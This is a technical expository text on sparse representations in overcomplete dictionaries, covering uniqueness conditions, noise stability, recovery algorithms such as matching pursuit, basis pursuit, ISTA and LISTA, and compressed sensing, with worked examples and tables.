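Most dictionaries are far from the Welch bound. Two random atoms in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768 = 0.036, but the largest of 8.4 million overlaps is about five times that. The table compares the coherence guarantee for the best conceivable atoms with a rough estimate for random ones.

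| Atoms (n = 768) | Lowest possible μ | Guaranteed k | μ for random atoms | Guaranteed k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 769 | 0.0013 | 384 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 1,536 | 0.0255 | 20 | 0.18 | 3 |
| 4,096 | 0.0325 | 15 | 0.19 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 0.0359 | 14 | 0.22 | 2 |

For the best atoms, nearly all of the loss occurs before the dictionary has twice as many atoms as dimensions. After that, the Welch bound levels off at 1/√n and the guarantee stays near √n/2.

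A dictionary with the best possible coherence can still have a low spark. *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices* (Fickus, Jasper and colleagues, 2017) shows that many dictionaries that meet the Welch bound have the lowest spark their coherence allows, exactly 1 + 1/μ. Bruckstein and colleagues, in contrast, write that such dictionaries have spark n + 1. One known design has 16 atoms in 6 dimensions, and every pair overlaps by 1/3. The atoms split into four groups of four, and each group sums to zero, so the spark is 4. Two atoms of a group add up to minus the other two, so not even two-atom codes are unique. Sixteen random atoms in 6 dimensions have worse coherence but spark 7, which makes three-atom codes unique. Fickus and colleagues call designs like the first one the "worst of the best" and show that coherence alone cannot give a better guarantee.

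### Typical codes

The coherence condition has to cover the worst code a dictionary allows. Its proof assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that their effects all add up. In a random dictionary, most overlaps are much smaller and their signs vary, so they largely cancel.

Bruckstein and colleagues tested this with 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions. The coherence was 0.424, which guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1, while the spark of 101 guarantees it up to k = 50. For each k, they built 100 signals from randomly chosen atoms with random weights and ran two standard search methods on them. Both methods recovered the true codes up to k = 26. For the spikes and sinusoids, they report that one of these methods, minimising the L1 norm, typically finds the sparsest code up to about n/4 atoms. When n is 256, that is 64 atoms, whereas uniqueness is guaranteed only up to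 15.

Even the spark gives a pessimistic limit for codes with random weights. Suppose a signal combines k random atoms with random weights, where k is smaller than n. The chosen atoms span a k-dimensional space. Any other k atoms can produce only a lower-dimensional part of that space, which has zero volume within it. There are finitely many such parts, so with probability 1 the signal lies in none of them, and its k-atom code is the unique sparsest one. For 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, this holds up to k = 99. Ties do exist between 51 and 99, but only for specially chosen weights. The search methods that failed somewhat above k = 26 therefore missed codes that were still unique.

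### Noise and the restricted isometry property

Measured signals contain noise, and a code that is unique without noise may not be recoverable with it. One unit of the atom (0, 1) and one unit of (0.6, 0.8) give signals about 0.63 apart, so noise of length about 0.32 can put the measured signal halfway between them. Two perpendicular atoms are about 1.41 apart and can withstand noise of up to about 0.71. The spark does not measure this separation, because it depends only on the size of the smallest group of atoms that is exactly dependent. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, observe that finding sparse codes is in general unstable under noise, and prove that stable recovery is possible when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary is favourable.

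Candes and Tao introduced a measure that covers noise as well as uniqueness. For each number of atoms s, the restricted isometry constant δ_s is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_s)‖v‖₂² ≤ ‖Dv‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖v‖₂²

holds for every list of weights v with at most s nonzero entries. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order s if δ_s is below 1, and in practice one wants it well below 1. No overcomplete dictionary can satisfy the inequality for all lists of weights, since D sends some of them to zero. RIP requires only that the sparse ones nearly keep their length.

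Stability follows from the same subtraction as before. Suppose a k-atom code z₀ produced the signal, the noise has length at most ε, and another code z with at most k atoms also fits to within ε. Then D(z − z₀) has length at most 2ε. Since z − z₀ has at most 2k nonzero weights, the left-hand inequality gives

‖z − z₀‖₂ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ₂ₖ).

The two codes must be equal if there is no noise. With noise, they can differ by at most 2.2 times the noise level if δ₂ₖ is 0.2, and by at most 20 times the noise level if δ₂ₖ is 0.99.

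Fickus and colleagues describe RIP as a numerically robust version of the spark and relate it to coherence. For atoms of length one, δ₂ equals μ, and δ_s is at most (s − 1)μ. Substituting this into the stability bound gives a version one can compute, which Bruckstein and colleagues also state. The bound weakens well before uniqueness fails. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions with the lowest possible coherence, the error in the code is at most 2.4ε for k = 5, 3.2ε for k = 10 and 8.4ε for k = 15.

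The bound so far applies to the sparsest code, which may be hard to find. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, prove a similar bound for the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that fit to within ε. If δ₄ₖ is 0.2, that code's error is at most 8.82ε. For codes that are only approximately sparse, they add a second error term proportional to the L1 norm of the weights outside the k largest, divided by √k. They point out that no method could do fundamentally better against arbitrary noise, because even someone who knew the correct support would make an error of about ε.

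### Which dictionaries have the property

Random dictionaries satisfy RIP for much larger k than coherence can guarantee. Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008), in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*, prove it by counting. For one fixed list of weights, a random dictionary changes the length noticeably only with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n. For one support of size k, it is enough to check a finite grid of at most (12/δ)ᵏ lists, where δ is the permitted distortion. There are at most (em/k)ᵏ supports. Adding up all the chances of failure gives at most

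2 exp(−cn + k[ln(em/k) + ln(12/δ)]),

where c depends only on δ. This is tiny once n is a sufficiently large multiple of k log(m/k). The number of atoms enters only through a logarithm, because what counts is the logarithm of the number of supports. The authors also cite a lower bound showing that no dictionary, random or not, can improve on this order of growth.

The constants in these theorems make their guarantees weak. If lengths may change by up to half, the proof needs about 7,900 dimensions to guarantee anything about combinations of 10 atoms out of 4,096. Candes and Tao computed explicit limits for their condition, which guarantees that minimising the L1 norm recovers the code. For large random dictionaries with twice as many atoms as dimensions, the guarantee covers codes that use up to 0.023% of the atoms, but in their experiments recovery worked up to about 17%. They call their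 bounds "overly pessimistic". These theorems are therefore good evidence of how the limit on k changes with n and m, but poor estimates of the limit itself.

Checking whether a given dictionary satisfies RIP is intractable in general. The definition covers every support of s atoms, usually far too many to check individually. Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that computing δ_s is NP-hard, and so is confirming that it lies below a stated value. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) also proves the second result, by setting the permitted δ extremely close to 1. A dictionary with suitably scaled atoms then satisfies RIP exactly when its spark exceeds s, so a fast test for RIP would also quickly determine whether the spark exceeds s. These results concern the worst case, and some dictionaries are easy to check. For example, when (s − 1)μ is well below 1, the coherence μ is enough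 to confirm RIP.

However, checking coherence can confirm RIP only for k up to about √n. Fickus and colleagues call this the square-root bottleneck, and in 2017 they knew of only one explicit construction that provably gets past it, by what seems an extremely small margin. Although nearly every random dictionary satisfies RIP, confirming it for a particular one is very hard. It is harder still for a dictionary learned from data, because its atoms are not random and the counting proof does not apply.

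### Whether more atoms mean more ambiguity

Adding an atom leaves all the existing dependencies in place, so it can never raise the spark or lower μ or δ_s, but it can leave them unchanged. Bruckstein and colleagues cite a construction from quantum information theory that combines n + 1 orthonormal bases with a coherence of 1/√n. For n = 256, that makes 65,792 atoms with the same coherence as the 512 spikes and sinusoids. A dictionary of random atoms keeps its spark of n + 1 however many atoms it has. Adding atoms therefore doesn't always make exact sparse codes more ambiguous.

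Adding atoms lowers the tolerance for noise. In the plane, evenly spaced atoms have spark 3 however many there are, so one-atom codes are always unique, but neighbouring atoms get closer together as more are added. The noise needed to make two neighbours fit equally well is the same as the largest one-atom error in the example from Fletcher and colleagues, so it shrinks just as fast. Choosing the wrong neighbour still reproduces the signal to within the noise, which does little harm in compression but matters when someone wants to know which atom was really there.

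Higher-dimensional spaces have more room, but they also have to fit many more codes. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a language model whose activations are sums of concept atoms, with a million concepts (m) and 100 active at a time (k). They estimate that recovering the active concepts takes about 920 dimensions. This figure is k ln(m/k) with the unknown constant set to 1, so it is only a rough guide. By the spark condition, 200 dimensions would be enough to make the sparsest representation unique if the atoms were random.

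A volume argument shows what goes wrong at 200. For each of the J possible supports, take a code whose k weights all have size 1/√k, with signs that make the signal no longer than 1. Such signs always exist, because the squared length averages 1 over all choices of sign. Now put a ball of radius ε around each of the J signals. If noise of length ε can never confuse two of them, the balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε. Comparing volumes gives Jεⁿ ≤ (1 + ε)ⁿ, or

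ε ≤ 1 / (J^(1/n) − 1).

For k = 100 and n = 200, the limits are:

| Random atoms | Spark | Noise tolerance, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 201 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 201 | 0.6% |
| 10,000,000 | 201 | 0.2% |

The percentages are relative to the L2 norm of the code. Every 100-atom code is unique in all three dictionaries, but in the largest one, noise of just over 0.2% is enough to make some pair of codes indistinguishable. With a million atoms, going from 200 to 920 dimensions raises the ceiling on tolerable noise from 0.6% to 49%, though a given dictionary may not reach it. By the same rough formula, ten million atoms would need about 1,150 dimensions for the 49% ceiling, only a quarter more than one million atoms need.

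## How a sparse representation is computed

Knowing that a signal has a unique sparsest code doesn't reveal which atoms it uses. The direct way to find them is to test sets of atoms in order of size, starting with single atoms, then pairs and so on, until one set reproduces the signal. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms has only 8.4 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. But at a billion sets a second, testing every set of ten would take more than ten trillion years.

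### Why no general shortcut is known

Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, considered the problem with an error tolerance ε. Given a dictionary and a signal, the task is to find the code with the fewest nonzero weights that leaves a residual of length at most ε. This problem is NP-hard, like computing the spark.

The proof reduces exact cover, a problem known to be hard, to sparse coding. Given n items and a list of triples of those items, the exact cover problem is to decide whether some of the triples together contain every item exactly once. Each triple becomes an atom with equal nonzero entries at its three items and zeros elsewhere, and the signal is a list of n ones. Each atom has only three nonzero entries, so at least n/3 atoms are needed to cover the signal, and n/3 are enough only if their triples don't overlap. The signal therefore has a code with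 n/3 atoms exactly when the exact cover problem has a solution. This still holds if we allow an error ε below 1, because missing even one entry causes an error of at least 1.

All the weights in such a code are positive, so the problem is still hard when negative weights are ruled out. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019) prove this in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result. It makes a fast method that works for every dictionary and signal unlikely, but it doesn't establish how often hard cases occur. If the atoms are perpendicular, for example, the best k-atom code keeps the atoms with the k largest overlaps with the signal. If k is fixed at 2 or 3, trying every support is feasible even for fairly large dictionaries, so the difficulty arises when k grows with the size of the problem.

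Small problems can also be solved exactly. Jokar and Pfetsch (2007), in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, used branch-and-cut, which discards a whole group of supports when a bound shows that none of them can beat the best code found so far. They used the exact answers to judge faster methods that have no general guarantee. People rely on those faster methods for large dictionaries.

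### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit builds a code one atom at a time. It starts with zero weights, so the residual e is the whole signal, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the overlap ⟨dᵢ, e⟩ of every atom with the residual.
2. Pick the atom whose overlap is largest in size, and add that overlap to its weight.
3. Subtract the atom's new contribution from the residual.

The table follows the method on the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) with the signal (1, 1).

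| Step | Overlaps with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Weight added | New residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1.4 | 1.4 to d₃ | (0.16, −0.12) |
| 2 | 0.16, −0.12, 0 | 0.16 to d₁ | (0, −0.12) |
| 3 | 0, −0.12, −0.096 | −0.12 to d₂ | (0, 0) |

Selecting the third atom first reduces the residual to 14% of the signal's length. But the final code, (0.16, −0.12, 1.4), uses three atoms when two would do. The weight of 1.4 was best for the third atom alone, and plain matching pursuit didn't revise it after adding the first atom.

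After choosing each atom, orthogonal matching pursuit uses least squares to refit the weights of all the atoms chosen so far. This leaves the residual perpendicular to those atoms, so the method never picks the same atom twice. With the third and first atoms in the support, the refitted code is (0.25, 0, 1.25), which reproduces the signal exactly, so the method stops after two steps.

The code (1, 1, 0) is just as sparse, so if the signal came from one unit of each of the first two atoms, orthogonal matching pursuit has found the wrong code. It missed the right one because the third atom lies between the first two and overlaps their sum more than either of them does.

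Chen and colleagues found the same mistake in a more realistic setting. They added two cosines of nearly equal frequency and decomposed the sum with a cosine dictionary that was four times overcomplete. Matching pursuit first picked a frequency between the two, then made alternating corrections in its remaining steps and never found the two original frequencies.

Refitting doesn't always prevent this. In an example by Chen, the signal is an equal mixture of ten spikes, scaled to length one. The dictionary contains those ten spikes and 1,014 other atoms, each a blend of the signal and a spike found in no other atom. Each correct spike overlaps the signal by 0.32 and each blend by 0.45, so orthogonal matching pursuit picks a blend first. The remaining blends keep the same advantage at every later step, so the method goes through all 1,014 before it picks a correct atom. After 100 steps, the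 residual is still about 20% of the signal's length, although the ten correct atoms would have reproduced the signal exactly.

Each step takes little computation. Computing all the overlaps takes mn multiplications, or about 3.1 million for m = 4,096 atoms in n = 768 dimensions. With a stored table of the inner products between atoms, updating the overlaps in plain matching pursuit takes only m multiplications, because adding w units of atom dⱼ to the code lowers the overlap of atom dᵢ with the residual by w⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩. The computation per step therefore grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. Extra atoms are a bigger problem when they fall between the correct atoms, as in these examples, because the first choice is then more likely to be wrong.

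### Basis pursuit

Chen and colleagues proposed basis pursuit to avoid committing to one atom at a time. It replaces the count of nonzero weights with the L1 norm:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x.

This problem is convex, because the average of two codes that fit also fits and has an L1 norm no larger than the average of theirs. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) describes the L1 norm as the traditional convex approximation to the number of nonzero coefficients.

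For the signal (1, 1), the exact codes are (1 − 0.6t, 1 − 0.8t, t). The L1 norm falls from 2 at t = 0 to 1.5 at t = 1.25 and then rises again. Basis pursuit therefore returns (0.25, 0, 1.25), the same code as orthogonal matching pursuit. If the true code was (1, 1, 0), basis pursuit misses it even though it considers all the atoms at once, because that code has a larger L1 norm.

Writing each weight as the difference of two non-negative numbers, u − v, turns basis pursuit into a linear programme. The task is then to minimise the sum of all the u's and v's subject to D(u − v) = x. Each atom adds two variables, while the number of equations stays at n. For a signal of 8,192 numbers and a wavelet packet dictionary, the programme has 8,192 equations and 212,992 variables.

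Chen and colleagues describe two ways to minimize the L1 norm. The simplex method starts from n independent atoms that reproduce the signal and repeatedly swaps one for another, choosing the swap that most improves the L1 norm. Orthogonal matching pursuit, by contrast, starts with no atoms and adds them. Interior-point methods keep every variable above zero at first and move through the middle of the set of allowed codes until it becomes clear which weights are approaching zero. The version Chen and colleagues used starts from the least-L2 code.

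In their test on a sum of six atoms, basis pursuit identified all six. Matching pursuit handled the spike and the sinusoid fairly well but made mistakes on four atoms that were close together in time and frequency. Basis pursuit also separated the two close cosines. The better answers usually took longer, as these times in seconds on a 1990s workstation show:

| Signal of 1,024 samples | Least L2 | Matching pursuit | Basis pursuit |
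|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of six atoms | 0.2 | 2.7 | 11.7 |
| Steady tone plus a tone of varying pitch | 1.1 | 183 | 150 |
| Gong | 1.4 | 51 | 448 |

Similar atoms make basis pursuit slower, because two codes can then have almost equal L1 norms and the solver must be accurate enough to distinguish them. Chen and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.1 for routine work but recommended 0.01 or 0.001 for separating close frequencies. They reported that computing time rises drastically as the tolerance tightens. At 0.001, basis pursuit took about eight hours on the gong signal. A version of basis pursuit that allows for noise took three minutes on a noisy gong signal at the same tolerance.

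### Iterative soft thresholding

The version for noisy signals doesn't require an exact fit. It minimises

½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁,

where λ sets how much fit to give up for a smaller L1 norm. Iterative soft thresholding, known as ISTA, solves this problem with a small change to the gradient descent that finds the least-L2 code. After each descent step, it moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount:

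z ← h(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz)), with h(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − ηλ, 0).

The function h acts on each weight separately. It sets any weight smaller than ηλ to exactly zero, so the codes become sparse.

Multiplying out the bracket shows how the atoms affect one another:

z + ηDᵀx − ηDᵀDz.

The term Dᵀx pushes up the weight of every atom that resembles the signal. The term DᵀDz lists how much of each overlap the current code already accounts for. For the three atoms, the matrix DᵀD is

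| | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| d₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| d₃ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Suppose the signal is the third atom. It overlaps the three atoms by 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so at first all three weights rise. Once the third weight is close to 1, the first two entries of DᵀDz are close to 0.6 and 0.8. These cancel the signal's overlaps with the first two atoms, and the threshold then reduces those atoms' weights to zero. This is called explaining away, because one atom's weight falls when another already accounts for the same part of the signal. Perpendicular atoms never suppress one another because the off-diagonal entries of DᵀD are zero.

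For the signal (1, 1), with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, ISTA produces these codes:

| Step | Code | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.65) | (0.16, 0.03) |
| 10 | (0.47, 0.32, 0.74) | (0.09, 0.08) |
| 30 | (0.35, 0.16, 0.94) | (0.09, 0.08) |
| 51 | (0.22, 0, 1.15) | (0.09, 0.08) |
| Limit | (0.19, 0, 1.19) | (0.10, 0.05) |

After ten steps, the fit barely changes, but the code still has three atoms, and the second weight doesn't reach zero until step 51. Between those steps, the code moves along the line of codes that fit equally well. The residual has no effect in that direction, so only the penalty moves the code, at a speed proportional to ηλ. Halving λ roughly doubles the number of steps. The two remaining weights converge to values slightly below the 0.25 and 1.25 of basis pursuit, because the penalty shrinks the correct weights too.

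FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, adds momentum. Before each step, it repeats a fraction of the last change to the code, and this fraction grows towards 1. In the example, this brings the second weight to zero at step 18. In general, the gap between the objective and its minimum after t steps is at most proportional to 1/t for ISTA and 1/t² for FISTA.

Extra atoms limit the step size. ISTA's standard guarantee requires the step size η to be at most 1/B, where B is the upper frame bound, the largest eigenvalue of DDᵀ. For m atoms of length one in n dimensions, B is at least m/n, so η can't exceed n/m. Random atoms in 768 dimensions allow a step of about 0.17 with 1,536 atoms, 0.09 with 4,096 and 0.01 with 65,536. Redundancy therefore slows choosing among codes that fit equally well, even though it can speed up finding one that fits.

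Near-duplicate atoms slow ISTA further. Suppose the code uses two atoms with an inner product of 0.99. Shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the fit, so each step removes only a fraction η × 0.01 of any error in how the weight is divided between them. With η = 0.09, halving that error takes about 770 steps.

*Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) compares how many operations a step takes under different implementations. Multiplying by D and then by its transpose takes on the order of mn operations. Using a stored copy of DᵀD takes on the order of m², or mk if the computer skips the zero weights, where k is the average number of nonzero weights during the computation. The paper also describes coordinate descent, which changes only the weight that would move furthest at each step and takes on the order of m operations per step. It reports that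 coordinate descent needs considerably fewer operations than FISTA to reach the same accuracy.

### The locally competitive algorithm

Rozell, Johnson and colleagues turned this competition into a model of a neural circuit in *Sparse Coding via Thresholding and Local Competition in Neural Circuits* (2008). Gregor and LeCun describe it as a continuous-time, biologically relevant form of ISTA. In the locally competitive algorithm, each atom has a node with an internal level uᵢ, which changes smoothly over time:

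τ du/dt = Dᵀx − u − (DᵀD − I)z.

Here τ sets the speed, and the identity matrix I removes each atom's overlap with itself. The output zᵢ is zero while uᵢ is between −λ and λ. Outside that range, it is the amount by which uᵢ passes the threshold. The signal drives each node in proportion to its overlap with that node's atom, and each active node inhibits nodes whose atoms overlap its own.

With the signal (1, 1) and λ = 0.1, the circuit settles at the same code as ISTA, (0.1875, 0, 1.1875). The second node receives an input of 1 from the signal, and the third node inhibits it by 0.8 × 1.1875 = 0.95. Its level is therefore 0.05, which is below the threshold, so it stays inactive. The first node receives the same input, but its atom overlaps the third by only 0.6, so its level settles at 0.2875 and it stays active.

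The agreement is general because, when the levels stop changing, u − z equals the overlaps of the atoms with the residual. This difference has size λ for each active node and at most λ for each silent one, which is the condition for a minimum of the objective that ISTA minimises.

The circuit needs a connection between each pair of atoms that are not perpendicular. With 4,096 random atoms, nearly all 8.4 million pairs overlap at least slightly, though only active nodes send inhibition. Two near-duplicates inhibit each other strongly, and if both stay active, the division of weight between them settles as slowly as it does in ISTA.

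### Where recovery breaks down

For random dictionaries, the success of L1 minimisation depends sharply on the number of atoms in the true code. The codes with an L1 norm of at most 1 form a many-sided solid in m dimensions, and a k-atom code with norm 1 lies on one of its faces. Multiplying by D flattens the solid into n dimensions. If the face stays on the outside, no other code with as small a norm produces the same signal, so L1 minimisation recovers the code. If the face ends up inside, some code with a smaller norm produces the same signal. The success rate is therefore the share of faces that stay on the outside. For large dictionaries with random Gaussian entries, mathematicians have proved that this share undergoes a phase transition, dropping abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as k/n passes a threshold that depends only on n/m.

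Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, tested whether other dictionaries behave like Gaussian ones. They solved 2,948,000 optimisation problems, each with a random sparse code and a dictionary from one of eight families, such as random zeros and ones or randomly chosen rows of a cosine transform. They counted a recovery as successful if the code was correct to six digits. In every family, the success rate passed 50% very close to the Gaussian curve. Statistical tests found differences between the families, but these shrank as the problems grew. The zone between success and failure also narrowed, in proportion to 1/√m.

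The theoretical curve gives these thresholds for random atoms in 768 dimensions:

| Atoms | k at the threshold | k that coherence guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | about 296 | 3 |
| 4,096 | about 182 | 3 |
| 65,536 | about 85 | 2 |

Extra atoms therefore lower the threshold at which recovery fails, but gradually. Having 43 times as many atoms cuts it by a factor of 3.5. The sparsest code stays unique well past these limits, so recovery fails because the solver minimizes the L1 norm instead of the number of nonzero weights. The threshold is higher if the true weights are known to be non-negative and the solver uses this.

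Donoho and Tanner caution that the entries in all their dictionaries have a certain "weak independence". A learned dictionary with many near-duplicates may lack this property, so the curve can overstate what can be recovered with it.

Other methods also fail when k is too large. Donoho and Tanner show an earlier simulation of forward stepwise regression, a statistical relative of orthogonal matching pursuit, which broke down at roughly the same point as L1 minimisation with 200 candidate variables and noisy data. Fast thresholding schemes that adjust the threshold as they go, instead of solving one fixed L1 problem, fail at clearly smaller k than L1 minimisation. In *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009) closed this gap with almost no extra computation by adding a fraction of the previous residual to the current one at each step. Their theory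 for this correction relies on random dictionaries.

### Learned solvers

All the methods so far start afresh for each signal. Gregor and LeCun instead trained a network to predict the code in a fixed, small number of steps. Their method, LISTA (learned ISTA), starts from the ISTA update written as

z ← h(Wx + Sz),

where ISTA sets W = ηDᵀ and S = I − ηDᵀD. Each repetition of the update becomes one layer of the network. LISTA keeps this form but learns W, S and the thresholds from examples, using the same W and S in every layer. For each training signal, a conventional solver first computes the optimal code, and training then reduces the squared difference between this code and the network's prediction.

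"Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding" reports tests of LISTA on image patches of 10 by 10 pixels, with learned dictionaries of 100 and 400 atoms. The table gives the squared error of the predicted codes.

| Method | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA, 1 step | 21 | 22 |
| Trained single layer, no S | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
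| LISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |

With a dictionary of 100 atoms, FISTA needed 18 steps to match one step of LISTA, and with 400 atoms it needed 35. The larger dictionary increased LISTA's advantage but also made the problem harder for LISTA. Going from one step to seven cut LISTA's error by about two thirds with 100 atoms, but by only about a third with 400.

Moreau and Bruna (2016) point out that ISTA and FISTA are optimal among general methods of their type, but do not use the structure of each problem or the distribution of the inputs. LISTA can do better because it only has to work on signals like those in its training data. So Gregor and LeCun do not guarantee that running the network for more steps than it was trained for will make it converge to the optimal code.

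Approximate codes can be good enough for some uses. Gregor and LeCun also trained a version based on coordinate descent and used its codes to classify handwritten digits. After ten steps, its codes gave an error rate of 1.42%, compared with 1.33% for fully optimised codes that took about 18 times as long to compute.

Without the matrix S, the trained single layer in the table cannot adjust one weight in response to another. It only multiplies the signal by W and applies a threshold. Gregor and LeCun give the example of two filters for edges at nearly the same angle. When the image contains an edge that closely matches the first filter, the single layer turns both on, because it cannot lower the second weight once the first filter has accounted for the edge. Standard sparse autoencoders have encoders of this form.

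## Redundant dictionaries in inverse problems

Often nobody has the signal x itself. A scanner, a radio telescope or a damaged photograph supplies p measurements that depend on it:

y = Φx + e,

where Φ is a known matrix with p rows and n columns, and e is noise. If p is smaller than n, infinitely many signals fit the measurements, even before a dictionary comes in. Sparsity can make up for the missing measurements. If x = Dz and only k of the weights in z are nonzero, then

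y = ΦDz + e,

and a solver can look for z as before, with ΦD in place of D. Each column of ΦD is an atom as the measuring device records it. The matrix has m columns but only p rows, so taking fewer measurements makes it more overcomplete. With 512 atoms in 256 dimensions, the ratio is 2, but with 64 measurements it becomes 8.

### Denoising, missing pixels and compressed sensing

In denoising, Φ is the identity matrix, and the only task is to separate x from e. When pixels are missing, Φ keeps the surviving ones, so ΦD is the dictionary with some rows deleted. The solver finds a sparse code that fits the surviving pixels, and multiplying that code by the full dictionary fills in the rest. In *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) learned a dictionary from a 12-megapixel photograph and used it to fill holes in the picture. They describe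 a typical setup as 10-by-10-pixel patches and a dictionary of 200 atoms, with each patch using about 10 atoms.

Deleting samples can remove all information about an atom. If the samples lost from the 256-sample recording of a tone and a click include the one with the click, that spike's column in ΦD is all zeros, and no method can recover it. The remaining samples still contain the tone because it runs through the whole recording. Compressed sensing avoids this by making every measurement a mixture of the whole signal, for example a sum of all n entries with random weights. An atom of any shape then almost certainly affects the measurements.

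Candès, Eldar and colleagues (2010), in *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries*, tested this on a simulated radar signal of six pulses, each about 200 nanoseconds long, with random arrival times and frequencies between 50 MHz and 2.5 GHz. Ordinary sampling would take 8,192 numbers, but they took only 400 random mixtures, 4.9% as many. Their dictionary had about 491,520 Gabor atoms, 60 times the number of dimensions. No pulse was identical to an atom, because the pulses had a different shape and their times and frequencies fell between those in the dictionary. The reconstruction still closely matched all six. Solving the problem a second time, with weights based on the first solution, cut the error by a factor of 3 to 4.

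### How many measurements a larger dictionary needs

The number of random measurements needed is of order k ln(m/k), the same expression as for random dictionaries. If the unknown constant is set to 1, a signal that uses k = 20 of m = 1,000 atoms needs about 78 measurements. The table shows how this number changes as the dictionary grows.

| Atoms | Measurements for k = 20 | Largest k for about 78 measurements |
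|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 92 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 124 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 170 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 216 | 6 |

For a code of k = 20 atoms, doubling the dictionary from 1,000 atoms to 2,000 adds k ln 2, or about 14, to the number of measurements. Each atom removed from the code lowers that number by about 4. The larger dictionary therefore reduces the number of measurements only if it shortens the code to 16 atoms or fewer.

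Whether a larger dictionary reduces the number of measurements needed depends on which atoms are added. A pure tone with a frequency exactly halfway between two Fourier basis frequencies spreads over the whole basis, and capturing 99% of its energy takes about 40 sinusoids. In 1,024 dimensions, the formula gives 130 measurements for such a code. Adding the halfway frequencies doubles the dictionary but makes the tone a single atom, which lowers the figure to 8. Adding a thousand random atoms instead would probably not shorten the code, and the figure would rise to 157.

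But the atoms that shorten codes most are often very similar to atoms already in the dictionary. In the radar dictionary, neighbouring atoms are nearly identical, and Mairal and colleagues observe that the atoms of learned dictionaries are generally highly correlated. If D is coherent, ΦD usually is too, and the standard guarantees for recovering z no longer apply.

### Recovering the signal without its code

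In many applications, this failure does no harm because the user wants only x, not z. Candès and colleagues illustrate this with a dictionary that contains the same atom twice. Measurements cannot determine how the code divides the weight between the two copies, but every division produces the same x.

Near-duplicate atoms behave almost like exact duplicates. Suppose two unit-norm atoms have an inner product of 0.999, and a solver gives a coefficient of 1 to the wrong one. The error in the code has length 1.41, the same as if the atoms were perpendicular, but the error in the signal has length only 0.045.

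The ordinary RIP for ΦD compares the length of the measurements ΦDz with the length of the code z. Candès and colleagues replace it with a condition they call the D-RIP, which compares the measurements with the signal. It requires

(1 − δ)‖v‖₂² ≤ ‖Φv‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖₂²

for every signal v that some set of s atoms can build. A second copy of an atom adds no new signals, so it can't violate this condition. The counting proof for random dictionaries also carries over, because a random Φ nearly preserves lengths within the set of signals that each support spans, however similar the atoms are. A number of random measurements of order s ln(m/s) is therefore enough for any dictionary.

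Their method looks directly for a signal. Among all signals v that fit the measurements to within the noise level ε, it picks the one that minimises ‖Dᵀv‖₁, the sum of its absolute overlaps with the atoms. They call this L1-analysis. If D is a tight frame scaled so that DDᵀ is the identity, the error in the recovered signal is at most

C₀ε + C₁T/√s,

where T is the sum of the absolute overlaps of the true signal outside the s largest. One version of the proof gives C₀ = 62 and C₁ = 30, although their simulations suggest that the real constants are much smaller.

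L1-analysis can recover a signal even when its sparsest code is ambiguous. The click train has two 16-atom codes, but only 32 of its overlaps with the 512 spikes and sinusoids are nonzero. For s = 32, T is therefore zero, and L1-analysis recovers the click train exactly if there is no noise. The formula s ln(m/s) gives about 89 measurements.

The theorem has an important limit, because a sparse code doesn't guarantee sparse overlaps. The recording of one tone and one click has a two-atom code in the same dictionary, but the click overlaps slightly with every sinusoid, and the tone with every spike. With s = 32, T/√s is about 3.8, which is larger than the signal's own length of 1.4, so the bound is useless. Candès and colleagues acknowledge that L1-analysis may be the wrong method for joined bases, and suggest splitting the signal into two parts and minimising the overlaps of each part with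 its own basis. When both bases are orthonormal, those overlaps are the weights, so this amounts to basis pursuit.

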